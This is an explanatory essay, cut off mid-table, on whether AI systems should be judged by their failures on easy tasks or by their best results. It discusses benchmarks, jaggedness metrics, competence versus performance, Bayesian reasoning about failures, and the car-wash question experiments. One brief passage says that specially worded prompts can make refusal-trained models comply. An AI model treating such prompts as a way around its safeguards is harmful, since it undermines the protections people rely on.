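# Judging AI by its failures on easy tasks or by its performance under favourable conditions

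## Two ways of judging what an AI system can do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, fail some questions that most people find simple. Yet with suitable tools, money and instructions, they finish work that few people can do. Anyone who forecasts how AI will affect employment, or how likely it is to cause a global catastrophe (harm to much of humanity), has to decide how much weight to give the failures and the successes. Sceptics tend to start from the failures, while people who expect rapid change tend to start from the best results.

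In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test made of elementary questions. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models from different companies got it wrong.

Four months earlier, the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) had described a much larger job in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and Sumner wanted to move all of it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. He gave most of the work to a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of the model ran in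 parallel for 11 days and wrote over a million lines of code, at a cost of roughly $165,000. Sumner thinks a human team would have needed about a year, but that is his own guess, and he has an interest in the matter because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. The finished product is better evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the new version since a release of 17 June. By Sumner's own account, quoted by the blogger and programmer Simon Willison (2026), hardly anyone noticed the change.

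### Two groups of users

People disagree about AI partly because they have used different products. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI who later led self-driving technology at Tesla, made this point on social media in April 2026, and The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* sets out his argument. One group tried the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, and judged AI by its silly mistakes and invented facts. The other group pays for the strongest models (at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6) and uses them in professional tools such as Codex and Claude Code for programming, mathematics and research. This second group has watched the models restructure whole code bases and find security holes without help. Karpathy concluded that the two groups talk past each other and that both describe what they saw correctly.

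For example, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI ran its voice mode on a much older and weaker model, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024, even though voice mode sounds like the most advanced product a company could offer. Someone who laughed at it in the spring of 2026 was therefore judging technology about two years old.

A newspaper test from November 2026 shows a similar but less clear gap. For The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave several systems the English reading and mathematics papers of South Korea's university entrance exam. A paid Claude model, Opus 5.5, got all 74 questions right. Free ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. Of the other 14, it answered two wrongly and marked 12 as unconfirmed. The free version of Perplexity, another AI service, scored 71 out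 of 74, so price alone does not explain the results. Timings, settings and tool use also differed between the systems, so the test cannot rank them, but it shows that a price tier is not an adequate description of what was tested.

Karpathy's explanation accounts for much of the dispute but not all of it, because the strongest models have odd weaknesses too. Karpathy himself said that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and slower in writing or advice. Late in 2026, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user had asked it to do, and he added that most of the feedback he had seen was negative. These users had encountered both the strengths and the weaknesses in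 a current leading model.

### From a prompt to an answer

When a user types a question, the software converts this text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. The model is a very large mathematical function that estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens requires running the function 500 times. The randomness is one reason the same model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

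The probabilities come from training, as Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). The model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and guesses that word. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual word more probable. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion parameters. Given a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he…, "deserved" should become likely and "grapes" very unlikely. Further training turns this text predictor into a system that can hold a conversation, follow instructions and write working code.

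Newer models also produce long intermediate working before they answer, which developers often call reasoning. This costs money because every token takes computing power. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls giving a model more reasoning time "inference-time scaling" and credits it with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Many products let the user or the provider set how much effort the model spends, so two people can get quite different work from a model of the same name.

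Tools also affect results. In the Korean exam test, some of the apparent difference in mathematical ability came from differences in reading PDFs. The formulas in the file reached Claude as garbled text, but by its own account it converted the pages into images, read those, and ran a short program that listed every possible case for two probability questions. Perplexity left two questions blank because it could not recover a chart and a graph from the same kind of file.

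The software that connects a model to its tools is called the harness, or scaffold. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* says the harness assembles the prompt, gives access to tools, manages memory and recovers from errors. The model writes a command, such as one to run a test, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the text. The model continues from there, and this loop repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. Programmers call a model that works in such a loop an agent.

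Sumner's project had an unusually good loop because Bun already had a large set of automatic tests in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. The same tests could run against the Rust code without changes, and every failure marked something to repair. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work, reading output for bugs, and prompting Claude to edit the loop when something went wrong. Before the new code replaced the old, the models had taken in 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input and produced 690 million tokens of output, far more than a free chatbot would use to answer a question.

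Harnesses also affect test scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in one harness and 62.7% in the neutral harness that the organisers use to compare companies.

### Capability, reliability and jaggedness

It makes little sense to ask what a model can do without saying how it was set up. Capability here means what a system can do reliably when someone directs it at the task under stated conditions, such as the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Favourable conditions are a set-up that testers choose so that the system performs at its best, and elicitation is the work they do to get that performance.

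Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what the system shows on a particular occasion. A pianist with cold hands plays badly but still knows how to play. We routinely make this allowance for people, and much of the argument about AI is over when to make it for machines. Reliability is separate from both, and means how consistently the system succeeds over repeated attempts and small changes to the task. An easy task is one that most people, or most people with basic training in the field, do correctly and quickly.

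A system has jagged capabilities if it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that look similar. The image comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used the model GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. On a task beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. The model is old now, but the experiment was early evidence that people can be worse off with a capable system when they misjudge what it can do.

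O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" to his post of 25 July 2024, which gave the example of a leading model that got the larger of 9.11 and 9.9 wrong. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, replied with a link to their paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same observation in 1988, when he noted that high-level reasoning was easy for machines and basic perception was hard.

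At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure the unevenness. For each task, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

This z-score gives the model's distance from the average person (or the average expert) in units of ordinary human variation. The researchers cap extreme values, for instance at 3 in either direction, and define the jaggedness index as the standard deviation of the z-scores across all tasks. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 0.91, mostly because it caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to show a trend, and the example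 only illustrates the method. Because the index measures how unlike ours a set of abilities is, not how strong it is, a system that beat people by the same margin at everything would score zero, and so would one that lost to them by the same margin at everything.

### Best, typical and worst

Many arguments about what AI can do mix up a system's best, typical and worst performance. *Humanity's First Exam* measures something close to each of these for the same models. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on its 544 prompts, which are grouped into families of four closely related questions.

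The five strongest models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt at a single prompt, a measure researchers call pass@1. When one success within a family was enough, all five reached 100%. This is a version of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When the models had to succeed every time, over repeated runs and related questions, they managed between 80.5% and 92.4% of families. This is a version of pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest figure, though it still failed at least once in about one family in thirteen. People can therefore cite the same study to claim either that the best models solve all of these problems or that they cannot be trusted with a child's worksheet.

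The exam's questions are also harder for models than everyday simple questions. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only questions where a failure would look absurd. Because the designers were looking for weak spots, the scores are not error rates for simple questions in general. Pass^k also measures how often a model fails, but not how serious the failures are. A wrong colour on a neon sign is harmless, but an agent that deletes a customer's records even once in a thousand jobs may be unusable.

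A single verdict of "capable" or "not capable" cannot serve every purpose, and forecasts of unemployment and of catastrophe may well need different answers from this list. An employer who wants software to take over a job cares about typical attempts, and also about the worst ones if nobody checks the work. Someone planning an attack with the help of AI might discard a hundred failed attempts to get one success, so the best result would matter most. For an accident or a loss of control over an AI system, the worst result could matter most.

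### The two positions

The case for judging AI by its failures starts from how we interpret people's exam results. When someone does well on a hard mathematics exam, we infer that they have a wide range of abilities, including some the exam doesn't test, because in people these abilities tend to rise together. Karpathy contrasted language models with the human brain on this point in a 2024 post quoted by The Indian Express. If the link between abilities is weak in language models, a brilliant result on one task supports few conclusions about similar tasks, and each failure on an easy question is further evidence that the link is weak. Users then have no good way to predict which tasks the system will fail. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, told the same newspaper that AI "does not have general intelligence" and has many different skills instead. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder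 of OpenAI who is far from dismissive of AI, has said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

This position is weakened by the fact that particular failures do not always last. Chollet was speaking in April 2026, shortly after the release of ARC-AGI-3, when leading systems could do almost none of it. GPT-6 Astra's scores came five months later. A defender can answer that new failures keep appearing, and *Humanity's First Exam* is decent evidence for that.

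People who judge AI by its best results argue that a success shows a task is possible, unless luck or copying explains it, and that anyone who can rebuild the set-up can probably repeat it. Failures on other tasks do not change this. The new version of Bun works whether or not Claude Fable 5 can read a neon sign. Set-ups are also mostly software, which is easy to copy, so what one skilled engineer arranges this year may be an ordinary product next year. On this view, failures on easy tasks mostly reflect which version, settings or kind of question somebody happened to try. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took this view a long way at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when he said people might look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence arrived. The term usually means a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Dario Amodei, who runs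 Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models might be six to twelve months away from doing everything software engineers do. Both men sell these systems, which is a reason to examine their evidence closely, though it does not make them wrong.

The weak point in this side's argument is the word "probably". The Bun rewrite had thousands of lines of existing code to imitate, an automatic check for nearly every mistake, and an expert who stayed to watch. We can't tell from the rewrite alone how many other jobs have all of these.

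Several careful writers accept part of both positions. Mitchell acknowledges AI systems' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and their help with long-standing open problems, and she agrees that such systems can replace human intelligence in some domains. But she objects to basing predictions on test scores, because a model may have met the questions in its training data or reached the right answer for a bad reason, and exams designed for humans assume that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Mollick uses the term "jagged AGI" for AI that is superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

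In a passage that Mitchell quotes in The Yale Review, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles the complex work that defines a profession. Their claim is compatible with every success in this section, because even if a system passed every test anyone can write, it would still be unclear how much of a lawyer's or an engineer's week those tests cover. Both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor in the writing group. The report, which does not necessarily reflect each contributor's views, also notes that AI systems can give expert-level answers in mathematics and science but have trouble counting the objects in a picture.

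## What a failure on an easy task shows

A system that gives expert-level answers in science but miscounts the objects in a picture invites an obvious conclusion, which is that it never understood the science. The reasoning has three steps:

1. People who can do hard things can also do easy ones.
2. This system fails an easy one.
3. So its successes on hard things do not show real ability.

Teachers regularly reason like this, often correctly. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests from other instructors. Even without direct evidence, the tutor has good reason to suspect that the student cheated or memorised the answers to questions the tutor had used before. A student who understood arithmetic would have done well on both sets of tests.

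The four researchers call the same reasoning about language models the robustness strategy, and they state it more cautiously. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough. When it fails on one of them, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because something else may explain its successes better. The researchers don't present this as proof, and they don't say how much less confident we should be.

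### Strange intelligence

People who can do hard things can usually do easy ones, but there are well-known exceptions. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily answer two, although the ark was Noah's. People also sometimes judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that psychologists conclude from this that people use shortcuts in certain situations, not that they are unable to reason about probability.

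Language models make mistakes that look similar. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. They had matched the question to a familiar answer too quickly, much as people do with the question about Moses.

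Even if the pattern held for every human being, the argument would still work only if abilities were correlated in machines as they are in us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, reject this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, they trace it to a linear model of intelligence, in which every intelligent being has a place, at least roughly, on a single scale. "Narrow" AI, such as a chess program, is below us on the scale, artificial general intelligence is about level with us, and superintelligence is above. If there were such a scale, one absurd mistake would reveal a great deal, because a system that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle could not be anywhere near our level.

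Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the scale exists. A total score would depend on which types of mental task were listed and how each was weighted, and equally defensible choices might give a very different total. There may also be no single quantity to measure. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, yet it is unclear why this should belong on the same scale as solving word puzzles. IQ tests may track something broader in people, but language models already score above the human average on them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes the models generally intelligent.

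They propose defining intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider, and there is no uniquely correct way to reduce this to one number. Something has familiar intelligence to the degree that it thinks like us, either in what it does or in how it does it. A dog is more familiar than an octopus in both respects. AI systems have strange intelligence. They did not evolve, they do not share our biological needs, and their architecture is very different from a brain, so we should expect them to combine superhuman abilities with blunders that few people would make.

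The main test case, which is older than today's chatbots, comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways no person would notice. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers had not learned the real concepts and had built a "Potemkin village" that works only on ordinary images. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of this kind of AI, wrote in 2018 that people were crediting such systems with concepts they did not have. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed experimentally that the classifiers were responding, quite consistently, to features of the images that humans cannot see. The wrong labels were therefore not random, and they did not show that the programs had learned nothing.

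Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions. Our mistakes about which line is longer would look ridiculous to a being that was not subject to the illusion, yet we don't treat them as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task, or on a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, does not show that it has a broad, human-like set of abilities.

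The comparison with optical illusions is a good answer to a sweeping verdict, but it should not reassure anyone who relies on these systems. People know about optical illusions and can get round them, for example by holding a ruler against the two lines. We also share most of our illusions with the people we work with, so their mistakes rarely surprise us. Users of a language model don't have similar knowledge of where it will fail. Calling a system "strange" also doesn't establish how uneven its abilities are, which has to be measured.

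### Competence and performance

Even if abilities did occur together in machines, a failure would count against a system only if a missing ability caused it. Linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky did so in 1965. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the two terms to fit machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student who cheats performs well without competence.

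The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, explains his point with a test in which somebody moves a boy's chocolate while he is away, and a child has to say where he will look for it. A child may understand that people can hold false beliefs and still fail because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model may fail because of the format of the prompt or the required form of the answer. The textbook concludes that one test result does not establish that a subject has an ability or that it lacks one. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* also credits Firestone with the point that the same conditions can hinder one kind of subject more than another. Treating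 a person and a machine identically therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that does well really has the ability, but they tend to assume that a model that does badly lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf describe three reasons a model can fail at a task despite having the ability.

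A model can fail an easy task because the task demands something unrelated to the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. They asked a model which sentence was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and they checked which one it rated as more probable. The models often did better on the probability check, since judging grammar is a separate skill from following it. Many people speak correctly without being able to state the rules. Unequal preparation can also mislead. In one comparison, humans had beaten models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the humans had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

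A model can also fail an easy task because it does too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who was making little lamps out of glow sticks and jars, and who needed bigger jars. The missing word was whatever was too large. After a few rounds of refinement the model favoured "jars", but with more rounds and no other change it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer.

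The remaining source is interference between processes inside the model. Researchers have trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Such a network can develop a general method for adding while it still holds answers it memorised earlier in training. The memorised answers spoil its results on new sums until further training removes them.

If every failure is dismissed as a slip of performance, no failure can count against a model, and the claim that it is competent can't be tested. We can avoid this by treating each excuse as a prediction. Anyone who blames the wording, the time limit or the lack of a notepad should be able to change that one thing and see the model succeed.

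People can still disagree about which demands are irrelevant. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance fell, which they took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. A person solving the puzzle also has to keep count, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet and hardly notices the effort. How one interprets the models' failure depends on whether one considers counting part of the ability being tested or a separate demand.

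### Whether the model attempted the task

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer because it was, in effect, doing something else. Harding and Sharadin adapt an old philosophical analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, over a range of suitable questions, whenever it "tries". They count a model as "trying" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, and they do not claim that the model has intentions.

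Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying by changing the question. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to reply "57" to every question will get this sum right, but it will also answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it is not adding. To evaluate a model, they would ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the answers that fail this test, and measure how often the rest are correct. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

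In the surgeon riddle, a model that says "the surgeon is his mother" after reading that the mother is dead has not responded to the detail that matters. By this definition, it was reciting a famous answer rather than trying to solve the riddle, so its mistake is no evidence that it would fail if it tried. The same goes for refusals. Harding and Sharadin argue that training models to decline harmful requests mostly makes them try less often, without lowering their chance of success when they do try. As evidence, they cite specially worded prompts that can make a model comply.

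This is little comfort to someone who needed the right answer, and Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this. They distinguish a general capability from a capability in a particular setting, such as a website where customers control only the wording of their questions. They also warn against crediting a model with an ability in an area where it tries on only a narrow range of questions. A model that could solve riddles but usually recites the answers is of little use to people who don't know how to make it try.

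### How much one failure should change an opinion

Failures are still evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much they are worth:

odds of incapacity after a failure = odds before × (chance that an incapable system fails ÷ chance that a capable system fails)

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose that an incapable system would fail an easy question 90% of the time, and that a capable system with a human-like profile would fail it 1% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds of incapacity by 90, so someone who started at even odds should now be about 99% sure that the system is incapable. But if a capable system would have a strange profile and fail this question 60% of the time, the failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same person should move from 50%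 to 60%.

What we knew beforehand also matters. Somebody who has watched the system do a lot of difficult work might start at 20 to 1 in favour of capability, which is about a 5% chance of incapacity. If capable systems are human-like, one easy failure raises that chance to about 82%. If they are strange, it raises it only to about 7%.

In practice we are not sure which profile to expect. In the table, we start with a 10% chance that the system is incapable and a 45% chance for each of the two kinds of capable system.

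| What the system may be | Belief before | Chance of failing | Belief after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, with a human-like profile | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| Capable, with a strange profile | 45% | 60% | 74% |
| Incapable | 10% | 90% | 25% |

One failure nearly rules out a system that is capable in the way people are. The chance of incapacity rises from 10% to 25%, but most of the probability shifts to the strange system. This helps to explain why a silly mistake can look decisive to one person and trivial to another. Someone who never considered the strange system can explain the mistake only by incapacity.

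If capable systems are strange, a success on an easy question is stronger evidence than a failure. In the example, a strange but capable system passes 40% of the time and an incapable one 10%, so a pass favours capability by 4 to 1. A failure favours incapacity by only 1.5 to 1 (90% against 60%), but five failures in a row on unrelated easy questions would favour it by about 7.6 to 1. Failures on five rewordings of one question would add much less, because they probably have the same cause.

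### Failures that people choose to publish

The calculation assumes that somebody chose the question in advance and would have reported the result either way. Screenshots on social media rarely meet these conditions, because people try many questions and post the funny answers.

Suppose that a good system fails 3% of puzzles and somebody tries 100 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

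1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A hopeless system that fails 90% of puzzles is practically certain to produce at least one failure too. Evidence that a system failed at least one puzzle therefore favours the hopeless system over the good one by only about 1.05 to 1. If the tester had picked a single puzzle beforehand and the system had failed it, the ratio would have been 30 to 1. A publicised failure means little unless we know how many attempts it took to find it, and people make a huge number of attempts with a popular product. Even a system that failed one easy question in ten thousand would produce about a hundred embarrassing failures in a million attempts.

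The altered pictures that fool image classifiers come from a deliberate search, so the same caution applies to them. A search can show that a weakness exists, which matters a great deal if an attacker might also look for it, but not how often ordinary users will run into it. Reports should give the number of trials and explain how the testers chose them, as *Humanity's First Exam* does. Companies that show off their best results create the opposite distortion, making their systems look more reliable than they are.

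### The sceptics' best reply

The strongest sceptics want to know whether a system can generalise, which means applying what it has learned to situations unlike those it learned from. A failure on a simple variation of a task is direct evidence about this ability, but only indirect evidence about others, such as skill in mathematics or science.

Mitchell makes this case in The Yale Review by citing an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

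Ignoring an irrelevant remark is part of what we expect from someone who understands a problem, so it hardly matters for Mitchell's purpose even if these models were competent at arithmetic and the remark about size distracted them. Marcus made a similar complaint when he called deep learning, the technique behind image classifiers and chatbots, "superficial". Chollet has argued since 2019 that AI researchers confuse two ideas of intelligence, success at particular tasks and flexibility in new ones. People who deny that general intelligence has arrived usually have flexibility in mind. A system that copes with new problems only when they resemble its training data does not meet that standard, even if it passes many exams.

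Bayes' rule supports the sceptics when the hypothesis is that the system generalises as people do. The 1% failure rate then applies, so the failure is strong evidence against the hypothesis. Pointing out the system's strange profile does not rebut the sceptics, because that is what they are claiming. The Apple result is also much better evidence than a screenshot because it came from a set of altered problems, although the models tested are now at least a year old.

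The sceptics go too far if they conclude, as the original argument did, that a model has no real ability because it does not generalise as people do. Millière and Rathkopf call one version of this step mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's solution cannot be general if the model reaches it differently from a human. A general method of adding would amount to competence at addition even if no human adds that way, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it would be useless for a new sum. Sceptics should be able to accept this standard because, like their own, it depends on how far a method works beyond the examples the system has seen.

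A definition can also decide the question in advance. Grzankowski and colleagues note that people usually feel discomfort when they meet evidence against their beliefs, and that some philosophical accounts treat this discomfort as part of what a belief is. On those accounts, a machine that felt no discomfort would have no beliefs, whatever it knew. Similarly, anyone who defines reasoning as making only human mistakes has decided, before any test, that a machine making other mistakes doesn't reason.

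### When a failure counts

A failure deserves much more weight if it persists when the tester repeats and rewords the question. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is given by (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For one failure this is 95%, so a single failure is compatible with a system that nearly always succeeds. Ten failures in a row lower the limit to about 26%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes reasoning, uses 128 attempts. If all of them fail, the limit is about 2.3%, and the paper treats a correct answer as practically impossible for the model in its current state.

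All 128 attempts could fail because of one unlucky phrase, so the wording has to vary as well. How much to vary it is a matter of judgement. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may still answer from memory if an old story is only given new names. A bigger change can add a new difficulty, as shuffling the alphabet may have done.

Testers can also help the model and see whether it still fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It divides a task into the steps it depends on, then measures the model's success with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with false answers to them. For the neon sign in *Humanity's First Exam*, a tester could tell the model which letter comes third in each word. If the model then named the colours correctly, its problem would be finding the letters. If it still got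 the colours wrong, that would be good evidence that it has trouble seeing or naming them.

The same applies to tools. A student who needs pen and paper for long multiplication can still multiply, and a model that miscounts on its own may count correctly by writing a short program. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the user will have those tools. An office that gives its staff a chatbot without tools cannot dismiss a failure by saying that tools would fix it.

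The test should also use a current model, and the report should describe it precisely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify the system tested, including the model's name and version, its settings, its tools, how the tester accessed it, and its output limit. Without these details, nobody can check whether a failure came from the leading model or from a weaker one under the same brand name, such as the one behind ChatGPT's voice mode.

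The most informative failures predict other failures. If models give the stock answer to an altered surgeon riddle, a sceptic can predict that they will also give the stock answers to other famous puzzles that have been changed in a small but crucial way. This prediction is worth making because it could turn out to be wrong. If it holds for puzzles that nobody has tried before, the original failure revealed a general weakness that users can watch for. If the models solve the other puzzles, the failure was specific to that riddle.

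For some models, researchers can also look inside the model for the cause of a failure. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, about the information it represents internally, and about whether it uses that information. In the story about the chocolate, a researcher might find where the model encodes the boy's belief, alter that encoding, and see whether the answer changes. This is the strongest kind of evidence about an ability, but it is rare. It requires access to the model's parameters, so most such work covers small models and narrow tasks, and van Duijn and colleagues found almost none for models working as agents.

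## Why capable models get easy questions wrong

In February 2026 a Mastodon user named Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread on social media. It suits experiments because it is short enough for researchers to change one part at a time and see what makes a model go wrong.

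Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, describes the largest early test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each of the 53 models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five chose "drive" every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. Rapidata, a polling company, put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten runs, about the same rate as the people polled.

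Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reason, that 50 metres is a short walk and driving wastes fuel. Some right answers were no better reasoned. On the first run, Perplexity's Sonar model chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten repeats, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time.

### A cue that outweighs the goal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance and the goal each contribute to the answer. They used seven models whose parameters anyone can download, because with these a researcher can read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score is

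s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so a positive number means that the model favours walking. Six of the seven favoured it in every phrasing of the car-wash question.

Li and colleagues first replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance to 100 km moved the score of those six models 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal from washing the car to buying a coffee. These numbers are unreliable because 100 km is a drastic change. With vaguer replacements, such as "not far from my home" for the distance, the ratio was only 1.2 to 19. They treat the ratios as a rough indication and base their conclusions on a better experiment.

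In that experiment they varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but distance should make no difference for the car wash. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would therefore favour driving equally firmly at every distance. None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need for the car only lowered the score for walking by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, and a score of 4.9 still means odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. It first favoured driving to the car wash at 2 km.

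The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got the car-wash question right in all six phrasings. But it only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so it took little to change its answer to driving. Its answers depended on the same two things as the other models' answers, but it happened to start nearer the right answer.

### Right answers that come from caution

If a model can answer "drive" because it leans towards driving in general, then questions where driving is correct cannot show whether it thought about the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by one small edit. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the problem of its weight and so reverses the sensible choice. They define selectivity as

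S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the option that respects the obstacle when the obstacle is there, and p(R) is how often it still chooses that option after the edit has removed the obstacle. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always plays safe scores 0. The table gives rounded results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Respects an obstacle that is there | Respects an obstacle that is gone | Selectivity |
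|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
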